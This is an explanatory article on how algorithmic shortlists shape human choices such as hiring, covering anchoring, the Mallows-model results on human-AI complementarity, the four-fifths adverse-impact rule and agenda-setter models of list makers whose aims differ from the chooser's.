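# How an algorithm's shortlist shapes a human decision, and who is responsible for the result

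## What it means for an algorithm to choose what a person chooses from

In many decisions, a computer program narrows a large set of options to a few, and a person picks from those. The person makes the final choice, but only after the program has ruled out most of the options. Recruiters, shoppers, doctors, welfare caseworkers and military officers all choose this way at least some of the time.

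In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023), the computer scientist Kate Donahue illustrates the arrangement with a hiring manager who has 500 applications for one post and time for ten interviews. An AI tool processes all 500 and returns a list of the ten most relevant applicants. The manager interviews those ten and hires one. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "curator" for an algorithm that narrows a set of items to a smaller one, from which a person picks her favourite. In the hiring example, the AI tool is the curator, the ten names are the shortlist, and the manager is the final chooser.

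### Leaving out, ordering and marking

The tool affects the manager's choice in three ways. It leaves out 490 applicants. It puts the remaining ten in order, as any on-screen list must. And it usually presents some of the ten as better, with a match score, a "top candidate" badge or a short summary that mentions one applicant's prizes and another's gap in employment. A researcher can vary each of these separately by swapping one of the ten for one of the 490, shuffling the ten names, or removing the badges.

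An order effect is a change in what people choose that comes only from an option's place in the list. If the manager hires the person listed first more often than the person listed seventh, even when the names are in random order, the order is affecting her choices. One explanation is anchoring, in which her own ranking of the applicants moves towards the tool's. Donahue describes it as a tendency to believe that items near the top are better, whatever their true quality. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in the full paper of the same title, therefore distinguish between tools that present an unordered set of names and tools that present a ranked list. The manager can apply a ranking she formed independently to an unordered set, but a ranked list can bias her ranking, weakly or strongly.

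Marking can work even when the options have no order. A gold star beside one of ten names arranged in a circle would still steer the manager. The strongest kind of marking is a default, the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, or that carries the label "recommended". If the hiring software sends an offer to the top-scoring applicant on Friday unless the manager intervenes, that applicant is the default.

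Omission differs in kind from ordering and marking, because the manager can discount a bad recommendation but cannot weigh an applicant she has never seen. Suppose the tool puts a weak applicant first and gives him a badge. When the manager interviews him and finds that he cannot do the job, she has evidence against the ranking and can move on. Suppose instead that the tool puts the strongest applicant in eleventh place, just off the list. She learns nothing about that applicant from her ten interviews, and if the person she hires is adequate, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. She won't find the mistake in the firm's records later either, since they will show how the person it hired performed but not how the other 490 would have done.

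Leaving applicants off the list also limits how often the manager can hire the best one. If the ten names include the best applicant for 80 of 100 vacancies, she can hire the best applicant at most 80 times, however good her judgement. Better interviewing brings her closer to that limit, but only a better or longer list raises it.

Omission is not harmful in itself. A manager with ten interview slots has to leave out 490 people with or without a tool, perhaps by skimming or by stopping after the first hundred applications, so the fair comparison is between the tool's omissions and hers. Leaving something out can also protect people from their own errors. Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has three possible driving routes. She prefers the first, but one time in ten she mistakes the second for the best, so alone she picks correctly 90% of the time. If a map service shows her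 only the first and third routes, she picks correctly every time, even though the service has left out her second-best route and kept her worst.

### Closed and open shortlists

How much an omission matters depends on whether the manager can consider candidates who aren't on the list. A closed shortlist limits her to the ten, while an open one lets her ignore them or add to them by searching the full set. The table compares both with the arrangements that people most easily confuse with them.

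| Arrangement | What the manager receives | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided choice | All 500 applications, in no meaningful order | Hire any of the 500 |
| Open shortlist | Ten names, with access to the other 490 | Hire any of the 500 |
| Closed shortlist | Ten names | Hire one of the ten |
| Single recommendation | One name | Accept it or refuse it |
| Full automation | News of who has the job | Nothing |

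Whether a list is open or closed depends partly on the person's workload, so inspecting the software cannot settle it. Donahue and colleagues assume a closed list, and one reason they give is that the person may lack the capacity to consider everything. That reason also applies to plenty of software that technically offers an open list. A manager whose screen has a "view all applicants" button but who has no time to use it is, in practice, choosing from a closed list.

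When an algorithm recommends a single option, the person can reject it but can't compare it with the alternatives. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an economic model of online shopping, distinguishes an AI assistant, which shows the consumer two products to compare, from an AI agent, which selects one product and leaves her only the decision whether to buy it. In the hiring case, a manager who receives one name can judge whether that applicant is good enough, but has little basis for judging whether someone better applied.

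In all these cases, the length of the list affects how much of the decision the algorithm makes. If the closed list is cut from ten names to one and the manager can't refuse it, the tool has made the hire. If the list includes all 500 candidates, without a ranking or badges, the manager is choosing on her own. Donahue and colleagues generalize this to a list of *k* items out of *n*: the algorithm acts alone when *k* = 1, the human acts alone when *k* = *n*, and they decide jointly in between.

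*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) makes this range adjustable. Its system uses a number between 0 and 1 to control how tightly it limits the actions a person may take at each step of a task. At 1, the person may take any action and keeps full agency. At 0, if the system's random variation is set low enough, only the top-ranked action remains and the person has no agency. A learning algorithm then searches for the setting that gives the best results over time. This setting is useful for engineering, but the range of permitted options is a rough measure of agency. For example, ten applicants from the same university with the same three years of experience give the manager less to decide than four who differ.

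A longer list also takes more time to search. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models a shopping assistant that cuts an overwhelming range of products to a small menu without direct access to what the customer wants. A longer menu is more likely to contain something she likes a great deal. She can shorten the search by describing her wishes more precisely, but that also takes effort. Our manager faces the same trade-off, since an afternoon spent on a careful brief for the tool may save her several interviews.

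### Yardsticks for a shortlist

Whether the tool helped depends on what the result is compared with. Complementarity means that the person and the algorithm together do better than either does alone. Suppose that over 100 vacancies, the manager would hire the best applicant 40 times on her own, and the tool would rank the best applicant first 50 times. The tool's ten-name shortlist includes the best applicant 80 times, and in those cases the manager picks that person 70% of the time. Together they hire the best applicant 56 times, more than either would alone, so they achieve complementarity. If the manager picks the best applicant in only 60% of those cases, perhaps because she relies on the tool's ranking, they succeed 48 times. She still does better than she would alone, but the firm would do better by always hiring the tool's first choice.

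Song and colleagues define uplift for a tool whose many users want different things. It is an increase in expected utility for every type of user, compared with what that type would get by choosing alone. Suppose the firm's sales manager and research manager use the same tool, and each would rate an average hire at 60 out of 100 without it. With the tool, the sales manager's hires average 70 and the research manager's 57. The mean rises to 63.5, but there is no uplift because the research manager is worse off. Averages of 66 and 61 would give the same mean and would count as uplift. Song and colleagues note that uplift is in one respect the weaker standard, since the joint result has to beat only the unaided person. The manager who went from 40 successes to 48 gained from the tool, even though the tool alone would have reached 50.

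Measuring complementarity requires knowing who the best applicant was, and measuring uplift requires knowing what each hire was worth to each manager. Experimenters can get this information by setting tasks with known answers, but employers almost never can. An employer can calculate the selection-rate ratio just by counting who applied and who was selected. The ratio is one group's chance of selection divided by another's, so 1 means equal chances. If 300 men and 200 women apply and the tool shortlists seven men and three women, the selection rate is 2.3% for men and 1.5% for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.64.

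The usual benchmark for this number is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces US law against discrimination at work. Under guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A ratio of 0.64 is below 0.8, so it would be a warning sign, but a weak one here. Replacing one man on the list with one woman would give six men and four women, which makes both selection rates 2% and the ratio 1. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and agencies may then look at evidence from a longer period. If the tool produced seven men and three women for each of 100 similar vacancies, the ratio would still be 0.64, but the choice of one candidate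 could no longer explain it.

Whether a hiring process shows adverse impact can depend on which stage is measured. Under the guidelines, agencies first examine the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they will not usually examine its separate parts. Suppose the managers who filled those 100 vacancies hired 60 men and 40 women. Men and women would then have had the same 0.2% chance of a job, and agencies would not usually examine the tool, even though women were much less likely to reach an interview. Under the guidelines, the evidence needed to justify a test also depends on how it is used. Evidence that justifies using a tool as a pass/fail screen to remove unqualified applicants may be too weak to justify using it to rank the rest.

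Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, also warn against using such statistical tests as fairness metrics, set in advance as targets for a model. Courts apply the tests after the fact, to decide whether a practice deserves closer scrutiny. A developer could tune the tool until its lists meet the 0.8 threshold without establishing whether its scores have anything to do with the job.

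The rule's official standing is in doubt. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action in November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines, still lets private plaintiffs challenge practices with a disparate impact, and auditors can keep computing the ratio whatever happens to the rule.

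### Where people meet such lists

Streaming services, search engines and route planners produce shortlists, most of them open. Donahue and colleagues give the example of a doctor who picks a label for a patient's record from the few that an algorithm suggests. In hiring, the volume of applications pushes employers towards shortlists. The number of US applicants per open role has doubled since spring 2022, according to LinkedIn data reported by HR Dive.

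The best recent figure for hiring comes from a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources professionals by SHRM, their US-based association. Of these, 39% worked in organisations that already used AI in HR, and recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of small ones. The 27% covers every use of AI in recruiting, including writing job advertisements, so the share of employers with automated shortlists must be lower, though SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. The share of applicants assessed by such tools could well be higher than the share of employers using them, since large employers use AI more and presumably receive more applications.

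### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what follows from stated assumptions, for instance whether a manager who ignores the tool's order does better with two names than with ten. A model that assumes managers ignore the order cannot show that they do, so researchers test this with controlled experiments, in which they assign different lists to people at random. Random assignment lets them separate the effect of order from the effect of omission, but the task is often artificial, with little at stake.

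Records from systems in use show what people did when the decision was real. They rarely show why, and they often cover only the options on the list, so they reveal little about the 490 applicants left off it. Interviews can reveal whether the manager ever pressed "view all applicants" and what she believed the score meant, though people are not always right about what influenced them. An auditor can submit applications that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's name, and observe which ones the tool drops. This gives the most direct evidence on omission, but it does not show what a manager would have done with the dropped applicants. Court cases can force companies to disclose how a tool works, and judges have to decide who is responsible for its output. But a case requires somebody with the knowledge and money to bring it, and an applicant who never learns that a tool left her out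 is unlikely to sue.

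## Models in which the algorithm and the person want the same thing

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias model a hiring manager and a tool that have the same criteria for a good applicant and differ only in the mistakes they make when judging one. The tool ranks all *n* applicants, with some error, and shows the manager its top *k*. She has her own ranking, also with some error, and hires whichever of the *k* she ranks highest. The pair succeeds only if she hires the best applicant, so hiring the second best is as much a failure as hiring the worst.

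Both rankings are random, so the model needs a rule for how likely each mistake is. The main rule is the Mallows distribution, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. A pairwise error is a pair of applicants that a ranking puts in the wrong order. The probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φ × number of pairwise errors), where φ is a positive number that measures accuracy. When φ is close to 0, all rankings are about equally likely. Each further error multiplies the probability by exp(−φ), which is about 0.37 when φ = 1 and about 0.14 when φ = 2.

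### Three applicants and a list of two

Suppose three applicants, A, B and C, are listed in true order of merit, and φ = 1 for both the tool and the manager. The weights of the six possible rankings add up to 2.056, and each ranking's probability is its weight divided by that total.

| Ranking | Pairwise errors | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
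| B, A, C | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% |

A comes first in the top two rows, so the tool alone or the manager alone hires A 66.5% of the time.

Now the tool shows its top two names, in no particular order, to a manager whose errors are independent of the tool's. She sees A and B when the tool's ranking is A, B, C or B, A, C, which happens 66.5% of the time. She sees A and C 24.5% of the time. In the remaining 9.0%, she sees B and C and cannot hire A. Her own ranking puts A above B in three of the six rows, which total 73.1%, and A above C in three rows, which total 84.4%. The pair therefore hires A with probability 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 0.693, which is higher than for either alone.

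The gain comes entirely from the cases in which the tool drops B. If the manager were no better at telling A from C than at telling A from B, she and the tool together would score 0.910 × 0.731 = 66.5% again. But C is further from A in merit than B is, so when the tool drops B, the manager faces an easier choice than she would have alone.

Anchoring reverses the result. In the model, a weight *w* between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the tool's ranking influences the manager's. The formula uses (1 − *w*) × her disagreements with the true ranking + *w* × her disagreements with the tool's ranking, rather than only her disagreements with the true ranking. At *w* = 0, she is independent of the tool. At *w* = 1, the true ranking drops out of the formula, and she treats the tool's ranking as the truth and makes random errors around it.

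With full anchoring, she picks the higher-placed of the tool's two names 73.1% of the time, regardless of who they are. The tool puts A first in 66.5% of cases, and she keeps that choice in 0.665 × 0.731 = 48.6% of all cases. It puts A second in 24.5%, and she moves A up in 0.245 × 0.269 = 6.6% of all cases. Together they choose A in 55.2% of cases, below the 66.5% she would get by always accepting the tool's first name, because she still makes mistakes but no longer adds any knowledge of her own. Raising her φ to 2 increases the total to 61.5% because she follows the tool's order more closely, but no higher φ would take it past 66.5%.

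### The two theorems

Donahue and co-authors prove that both patterns hold for more than three applicants. Theorem 1 shows that when errors are independent, the tool and the manager are equally accurate, and the list has two names, the tool and the manager together are strictly more likely to hire the best applicant than either is alone. This holds for any number of applicants and any value of φ. Theorem 2 shows that under full anchoring, the two together always do worse than the tool alone, for any list of two or more names that leaves somebody out and any combination of accuracies.

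Both proofs compare the cases in which the manager changes the outcome. In a "good event" the tool puts someone else first, but A is on the list and the manager picks A. In a "bad event" the tool puts A first and the manager picks someone else. The pair beats the tool alone if good events are more likely than bad ones.

The proofs match good events to bad events one to one by swapping A with the tool's first choice in both rankings. For example, if the tool ranks the applicants C, A, B and the manager ranks them A, B, C, she sees C and A and hires A. These rankings contain two errors in total. Swapping A and C gives A, C, B for the tool and C, B, A for the manager, who now hires C. The new rankings contain four errors in total. At φ = 1, the good event is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the bad one.

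Some matches are less lopsided. In a good event with a two-name list, A must be second in the tool's ranking, so the swap removes exactly one error from that ranking and adds at least one to the manager's. If the tool and the manager have the same φ, these changes at worst cancel out, and in matches like the one above the good event is more likely. This proves Theorem 1. In the worked example, good events make up 18.6% of all cases and bad events 15.9%.

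Under full anchoring, the manager's errors are measured from the tool's order. Swapping A and C in both rankings only changes the labels in that comparison, so her ranking is exactly as likely as before, given the tool's. The swap also moves the tool's ranking closer to the truth, which makes that ranking more likely. Every bad event is therefore more probable than its good partner. In the example, the bad events total 17.9% and the good ones 6.6%.

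Theorem 2 compares the manager and tool together with the tool alone. Even a fully anchored manager can do better with the tool than she would unaided. A manager with φ = 1 succeeds 66.5% of the time alone and 70.7% if she anchors on a tool with φ = 3, though that tool would succeed 95.0% of the time without her.

The argument for Theorem 1 depends on the list having two names, because a swap can remove several errors from the tool's ranking when the list is longer. *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, a follow-up by Shahkar, Song and colleagues, removes this restriction. If the tool and the manager have identical error patterns and both are most likely to rank the best applicant first, the pair gains with a list of any length from two names to all but one of the applicants. The result also holds under the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chance of choosing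 an option is proportional to a weight that grows with its apparent value.

Their formulas also let us apply the Mallows distribution to longer lists. Let Z(*m*) be the sum of the first *m* terms of 1 + exp(−φ) + exp(−2φ) + …. The tool ranks the best of *n* applicants first with probability 1/Z(*n*) and includes that person in its top *k* with probability Z(*k*)/Z(*n*). The tool may therefore produce a useful shortlist even if it is too unreliable to choose whom to hire. With 500 applicants and φ = 0.1, its first choice is the best applicant only 9.5% of the time, but its ten-name list includes that applicant 63.2% of the time.

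### When one of them is the better judge

The manager and the tool need not be equally accurate, and a shortlist from a weaker tool can hurt an expert. If the manager has φ = 2 and the tool still has φ = 1, she hires A 86.7% of the time on her own. When she chooses from the tool's two names, she prefers A to B 88.1% of the time and A to C 97.0% of the time, so she hires A 0.665 × 0.881 + 0.245 × 0.970 = 82.3% of the time.

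The tool leaves A off the list 9.0% of the time whoever the manager is, but this hurts an expert more because she would usually have hired A. Omissions lower her chance of hiring A by 7.8 percentage points, while the list prevents a mistake, by dropping the applicant she wrongly preferred, in only 3.5% of cases. For the manager with φ = 1, omissions lower the chance of hiring A by 6.0 points, and the list prevents a mistake in 8.8% of cases.

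With the roles reversed, a tool with φ = 2 lists A 98.4% of the time, but a manager with φ = 1 must then choose A from the list. The pair succeeds 0.867 × 0.731 + 0.117 × 0.844 = 73.3% of the time, nine percentage points less than when the expert chooses last. Lemma 4 shows that, with three applicants and a two-name list, a pair with unequal accuracies always does better when the more accurate party makes the final choice. (The inequality in the lemma's formal statement is reversed, but the prose and the proof agree with these figures.) Once a tool nearly always lists the best applicant, making it more accurate achieves little, while better judgement by the manager directly raises the success rate.

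Neither of these unequal pairs achieves complementarity, because the more accurate party would do better alone. Lemma 2 gives conditions under which a manager benefits from a less accurate tool, again with three applicants and two names on the shortlist. The tool's φ must be at least the manager's φ divided by 1.3 and at least the manager's φ minus 0.3. For example, a manager with φ = 2 benefits from any less accurate tool with φ of at least 1.7.

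The lemma gives a safe range, and inequalities in the paper's appendix give the exact one. A manager who succeeds 66.5% of the time alone forms a complementary pair with any tool that succeeds between 58.7% and 70.4% of the time. For the expert, who succeeds 86.7% of the time, the tool's rate must be between 80.7% and 87.9%. She can therefore gain from a tool six points worse than she is, but she can't improve on the results of a tool even two points better. In a plain-language summary from 2023, Donahue notes that algorithms already outperform people in many of the settings that use them, and concludes that complementarity there will probably be "extremely hard to achieve".

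### Partial anchoring

Few managers are likely to completely ignore or completely adopt a tool's order. In the three-applicant example with φ = 1 for both, an anchoring weight of 0.25 lowers the pair's success rate from 69.3% to 66.1%, slightly worse than either alone, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 62.4%. The pair does better than either alone only when the weight is below about 0.22.

Donahue and co-authors simulated partial anchoring with five applicants and an algorithm and person of equal accuracy. They tested every list length from one to five with anchoring weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, averaging ten trials of 50,000 simulated choices for each combination. At intermediate weights, the algorithm and person together did better than either alone when the weight was small, the list was short, or both. When anchoring is strong, the best list can contain a single name, which leaves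 the decision to the algorithm.

The results looked much the same in a random utility model, so they do not depend on the peculiarities of the Mallows distribution. In this model, each applicant has a true value, which the tool and the manager each estimate with normally distributed noise. Anchoring shifts the manager's estimate of an applicant towards the value that corresponds to the applicant's place in the tool's ranking.

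### Are the errors independent?

The evidence suggests that people and AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a system was behaving deceptively. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, close to the equal accuracy that Theorem 1 assumes. Both were wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. Across human–model pairs, the correlation between errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between two different models.

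Errors were closer to independent in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), which compares two fine-tuned language models, acting together, with a majority vote of experts on 89 research pitches in management. The models and the experts were both wrong on 20 pitches, and about 19 would be expected if their errors were independent. But the models were right on 56 pitches (63%) and the experts on 37 (42%), and independent errors do not help much when the gap in accuracy is this wide. In the three-applicant model, a final chooser as accurate as those experts can improve on a tool only if the tool is right at most 44% of the time.

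Correlated errors do less damage than anchoring, though both break the assumption of independence. Suppose the manager's ranking is identical to the tool's in 41% of cases, because they rely on the same facts, and independent in the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.41, and the pair in the worked example succeeds 68.2% of the time, keeping more than half of its gain. The damage is smaller because the manager accepts the tool's first choice when their rankings match, whereas an anchored manager adds new errors to the tool's.

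A shared bias is more serious. Shahkar and colleagues consider a tool and a manager who both tend towards the same wrong ranking, as they might if both had learned from the same past hires. With four applicants, φ = 1 and a shared tendency to place the best applicant third, either alone hires the best applicant 8.7% of the time, but the pair does so only 6.3% of the time, because the second judgement repeats the first one's mistake. If they tend to rank different wrong applicants first, each can filter out the other's top choice, and the pair does better.

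The same researchers tested these predictions by pairing six open-source language models on multiple-choice questions. In each pair, one model kept three of the four answers and the other picked from those. The researchers calculated the results from each model's answer probabilities, without asking the second model again. Pairing tended to reduce accuracy on questions where both models favoured the same wrong answer. Across all questions, most pairs were no more accurate than the better of their two models. The pairs that did improve usually combined models of similar accuracy, with the more accurate one choosing last, as Donahue's asymmetry would predict.

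A list can also create correlation between a person's judgments and the algorithm's where there was little before. Shi and colleagues showed raters in one condition three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. They shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that position could not reveal the model's ranking. On questions that the model alone got wrong, these raters were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters, while overall accuracy barely changed. Shi and colleagues caution that such differences between conditions have not been shown to be causal. If the list did cause the drop, shuffling names is not enough to keep a manager independent, because the list's content can influence her too. The formal anchoring weight covers only the influence of order.

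Even a perfectly rational manager has a further problem if she does not know how good the tool is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who combines her own estimate with an AI's prediction. If she knows the AI's quality, she can benefit from any new information in the prediction. If she knows only that the prediction has some minimum link to the truth, she can still guarantee herself a gain when her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated or uncorrelated. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires the AI to be better, or her own estimate to be noisier, in proportion to the correlation.

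Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Instructing the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. They studied numerical predictions, not shortlists, but correlated errors are a problem for shortlists too. A shortlist helps an expert only within narrow ranges of accuracy, and a firm can't tell whether it is inside one without measuring the accuracy of both the algorithm and the expert.

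### One best applicant, a closed list and free search

Counting only the best applicant as a success exaggerates some losses. When the expert with φ = 2 uses the weaker tool's list, she hires A less often, but B gets most of the jobs that A loses. If A is worth 100 to the firm, B 90 and C nothing, the average value of her hires falls only from 97.2 to 96.6, a much smaller loss than you would expect from the drop in her success rate. Shahkar and colleagues prove that a person and an algorithm of equal accuracy still gain from working together when lesser options have some value, provided that both tend towards the true order. Song and colleagues also give every item a value to study curators whose preferences differ from the user's, which the next section covers.

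Another restriction is that the manager cannot look beyond the list. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) drops this restriction. In its model, a firm sees the tool's whole ranking and also knows which candidates already have jobs. Employed candidates are harder to recruit, but the best candidates are more likely to be employed. The paper shows that when one candidate is a star and the others are equally good, the firm should choose either the highest-ranked employed candidate or the highest-ranked unemployed one.

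Suppose only the star has any value to the firm, and the star is unemployed with probability 20% and each of the others with probability 60%. The odds of being unemployed are then 0.25 for the star and 1.5 for the others, a ratio of 6. If being employed halves a candidate's value to the firm, because the candidate may refuse the job, the ratio falls to 3. The firm should then choose the highest-ranked employed candidate over an unemployed candidate in first place, as long as the star is at most three times as likely to be in first place as in the employed candidate's place. A closed list of two might not include that employed candidate.

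When the ranking is more accurate, the firm does not search as far down the list, but it does not always make more offers to the top-ranked candidate. That candidate is more likely to be the star, and therefore more likely to have a job already, so a firm that prefers unemployed candidates may skip the top-ranked one more often.

The last assumption is that considering more applicants takes no extra effort. This is built into the Mallows distribution. With φ = 1, a manager working alone finds the best of three applicants 66.5% of the time and the best of 500 63.2% of the time, because applicants far down the true order hardly ever confuse her and she never gets tired or runs out of time. A real manager with 500 applications would skim, so the model makes unaided choice look better than it is. This matters most for the expert. If considering three applicants instead of two lowered her φ from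 2 to below 1.7, she would do better with the weaker tool's list than without it.

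## Models in which the list maker and the person want different things

Many list makers have aims of their own. A recruitment agency may earn a higher fee on some applicants than on others, and a shopping site may earn commission only on some products. Long before recommendation software existed, economists and political scientists modelled this conflict in work on who controls the agenda of a vote.

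### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) study a "setter" who puts a single proposal to the voters. If the voters reject it, a fallback called the status quo takes effect. A typical setter is a school superintendent who wants a large budget.

Suppose the school gets nothing if the vote fails, the deciding voter wants a budget of $4 million, and the superintendent wants $10 million. The voter cares only about how close the budget is to $4 million, so she prefers anything between zero and $8 million to no budget. The superintendent asks for just under $8 million, and the voter says yes. Nobody has deceived her, and yes is her better option, but she is barely better off than she would be with no budget. The superintendent gets almost the largest budget the voter would accept.

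A longer list would not help her if the superintendent also picked the additional options. If offered 7.9, 9 and 12, she would still take 7.9. A rival who could propose 5 would help her, and another who could then propose 4.5 would help her more. In the standard theory of majority voting, such competition moves the result to the median voter's ideal, which here is 4.

A better fallback also helps the voter. If the school kept $2 million after a failed vote, the superintendent could get only $6 million, and if it kept $3 million, he could get only $5 million. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor the same new bridge in either case. They also warn that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes government agencies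 justify their spending from nothing, could raise budgets for services that nobody wants to lose. For a manager with a closed shortlist, the fallback is whatever happens if she hires nobody from it. A recruitment agency therefore has more power over her if the post would stay empty than if she has a good internal candidate.

The superintendent in this example knows what the voter wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who doesn't, and who can offer a menu. Suppose the voter's ideal budget is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10, and the superintendent's loss is the square of the budget's distance from 10. The best single offer is then about 6.7, which the voter rejects a third of the time, and the average loss is 40.7. Letting the voter pick any budget from 0 to 10 lowers the average loss to 33.3, because the budget never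 falls back to zero. Kartik and colleagues show that under reasonable conditions this full menu is the proposer's best choice, and that it largely removes the proposer's bargaining power. The voter gets less freedom when her preferences are more likely to match the proposer's, because a narrow menu is then less likely to be vetoed.

A setter who can make several proposals in a row may do better than one who makes a single offer. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a setter who adapts each proposal to the default left by earlier votes. The setter always gets its favourite outcome, whatever the original default, even though the legislators look ahead. This result requires several voters, because a lone manager could refuse every proposal and keep the default. A hiring panel that votes has less protection.

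All these results depend on strict rules about who may propose, what each side knows and how people vote. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) himself wrote that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But some software comes close to that structure, because only one party can write the list.

### A curator with different tastes and no strategy

Song and colleagues study a misaligned curator that does not take the person's response into account. It works like the tool in the previous section, random errors included, but its ranking of the options differs from the person's. The map service that raised Alice's success from 90% to 100% is misaligned in this sense. A service that shared her ranking would have shown her the two best routes, and she would still have confused them one time in ten.

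The three applicants from the previous section show the same effect. The manager ranks them A, B, C, with an accuracy of φ = 1. The table gives her chance of hiring each one, depending on which applicants she sees.

| Applicants she sees | Hires A | Hires B | Hires C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| A and B | 73.1% | 26.9% | – |
| A and C | 84.4% | – | 15.6% |
| B and C | – | 73.1% | 26.9% |

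A tool that ranks candidates as the person hiring does, and makes no errors, shows her A and B. If the tool instead ranks C above B, it shows her A and C, and she hires A more often because A is easier to tell apart from C than from B.

Song and colleagues generalize this by comparing two curators that differ only in the order of two options. Moving the better option below the worse one makes the person less likely to end up with the better one and more likely to end up with any of the others, because each of them now faces a weaker rival more often. The change helps her if both swapped options are worthless to her, and hurts her if the demoted option is her favourite. So when only her favourite has any value to her, the best curator ranks it first and the rest in the reverse of her own order. The worst curator ranks it last and keeps the rest in her order.

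A curator that could identify a person's favourite option with certainty could show only that option. The result is useful when the curator makes errors or gives many people the same list.

The benefit disappears if the dropped option is nearly as good as the favourite. If A is worth 100 to the manager, B 90 and C nothing, her choice is worth 97.3 on average with A and B on the list, 88.5 with no list, and 84.4 with A and C. Dropping B is better for her than dropping C only if B is worth less than about 42, and better than having no list only if B is worth less than about 73.

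Her own accuracy matters as well. A manager who chooses almost at random will take the rival about half the time, so she needs the rival to be as good as possible. For options of middling value, Song and colleagues find that misalignment helps if another option is worth far more than both swapped options and the person is accurate enough to benefit from the wider gap between that option and its rival. No single ranking of curators holds for everyone. With ten options, a curator that reverses the bottom five can be better or worse than an aligned one, depending on how accurate the person and the curator are.

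### One list for many people

Most tools serve people with different tastes. Song and colleagues prove that a curator can achieve the highest average value across all users without choosing its list at random. A random curator's value is an average over the lists it might show, and at least one of those lists must do as well as that average, so always showing that list is at least as good as randomizing.

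Finding the best list is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is difficult because a good list includes the favourites of many users without listing together options that those users confuse. Typical cases are easier. With 20 options and up to 720 types of user, a standard optimization method found the best list in under three minutes.

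The list that is best on average may still harm a minority. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the list will suit the 99%. Uplift requires every type of user to gain, and achieving it sometimes takes randomness. Suppose three managers use the same tool to choose from 100 applicants. Each manager values only one applicant, a different one for each, and judges so poorly that she would succeed 1% of the time alone. A fixed list of two names always leaves out at least one manager's favourite, which reduces her chance to zero. If the tool instead ranks the three favourites first with probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth, even the third manager sees her favourite at least one time in eight. She picks it about half of those times, so she succeeds at least 6% of the time.

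A little randomness need not do much harm, because a manager who badly wants the occasional extra name will usually pick it, while the others will mostly ignore it. When the list has room for the favourite of every type of manager, the curator can show exactly those favourites without any randomness. In general, though, even deciding whether uplift is possible is NP-hard.

In one simulation with six options, requiring uplift lowered the highest achievable average value from 0.989 to 0.954, where a favourite is worth 1. Song and colleagues also simulated restaurant menus from about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, with three of five kinds on each menu. The menu with the highest average value benefited far fewer people than one based on the most common ranking, which only 2.5% of people held. Once the simulated diners became accurate enough, every fixed menu helped a smaller share of them.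 The rankings were real, but the researchers added the diners' errors and assigned the values themselves, so the simulation can't show how often real menus do harm.

### The same tastes, with a strategy

Suppose a recruitment agency prefers B, then A, then C, because B brings the highest fee. If its software lists the agency's top two, the manager sees A and B. She hires A 73.1% of the time, more often than she would alone, so the agency's different preferences do not harm her.

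Suppose instead that the agency wants the manager to hire B. According to the table, the list most likely to achieve this is B and C. The manager then hires B 73.1% of the time and never hires A. If she made no mistakes, she would always hire A from the first list and B from the second.

The agency's ranking and the manager's freedom to choose are the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the agency picks the list by predicting her response and using the prediction for its own ends. Song and colleagues assume that their algorithm does not do this, and say that it is not a rational agent. (The designer in their results for many users does predict how people will choose, but for the users' benefit.) The setter model assumes that the proposer predicts the response and uses the prediction for its own ends.

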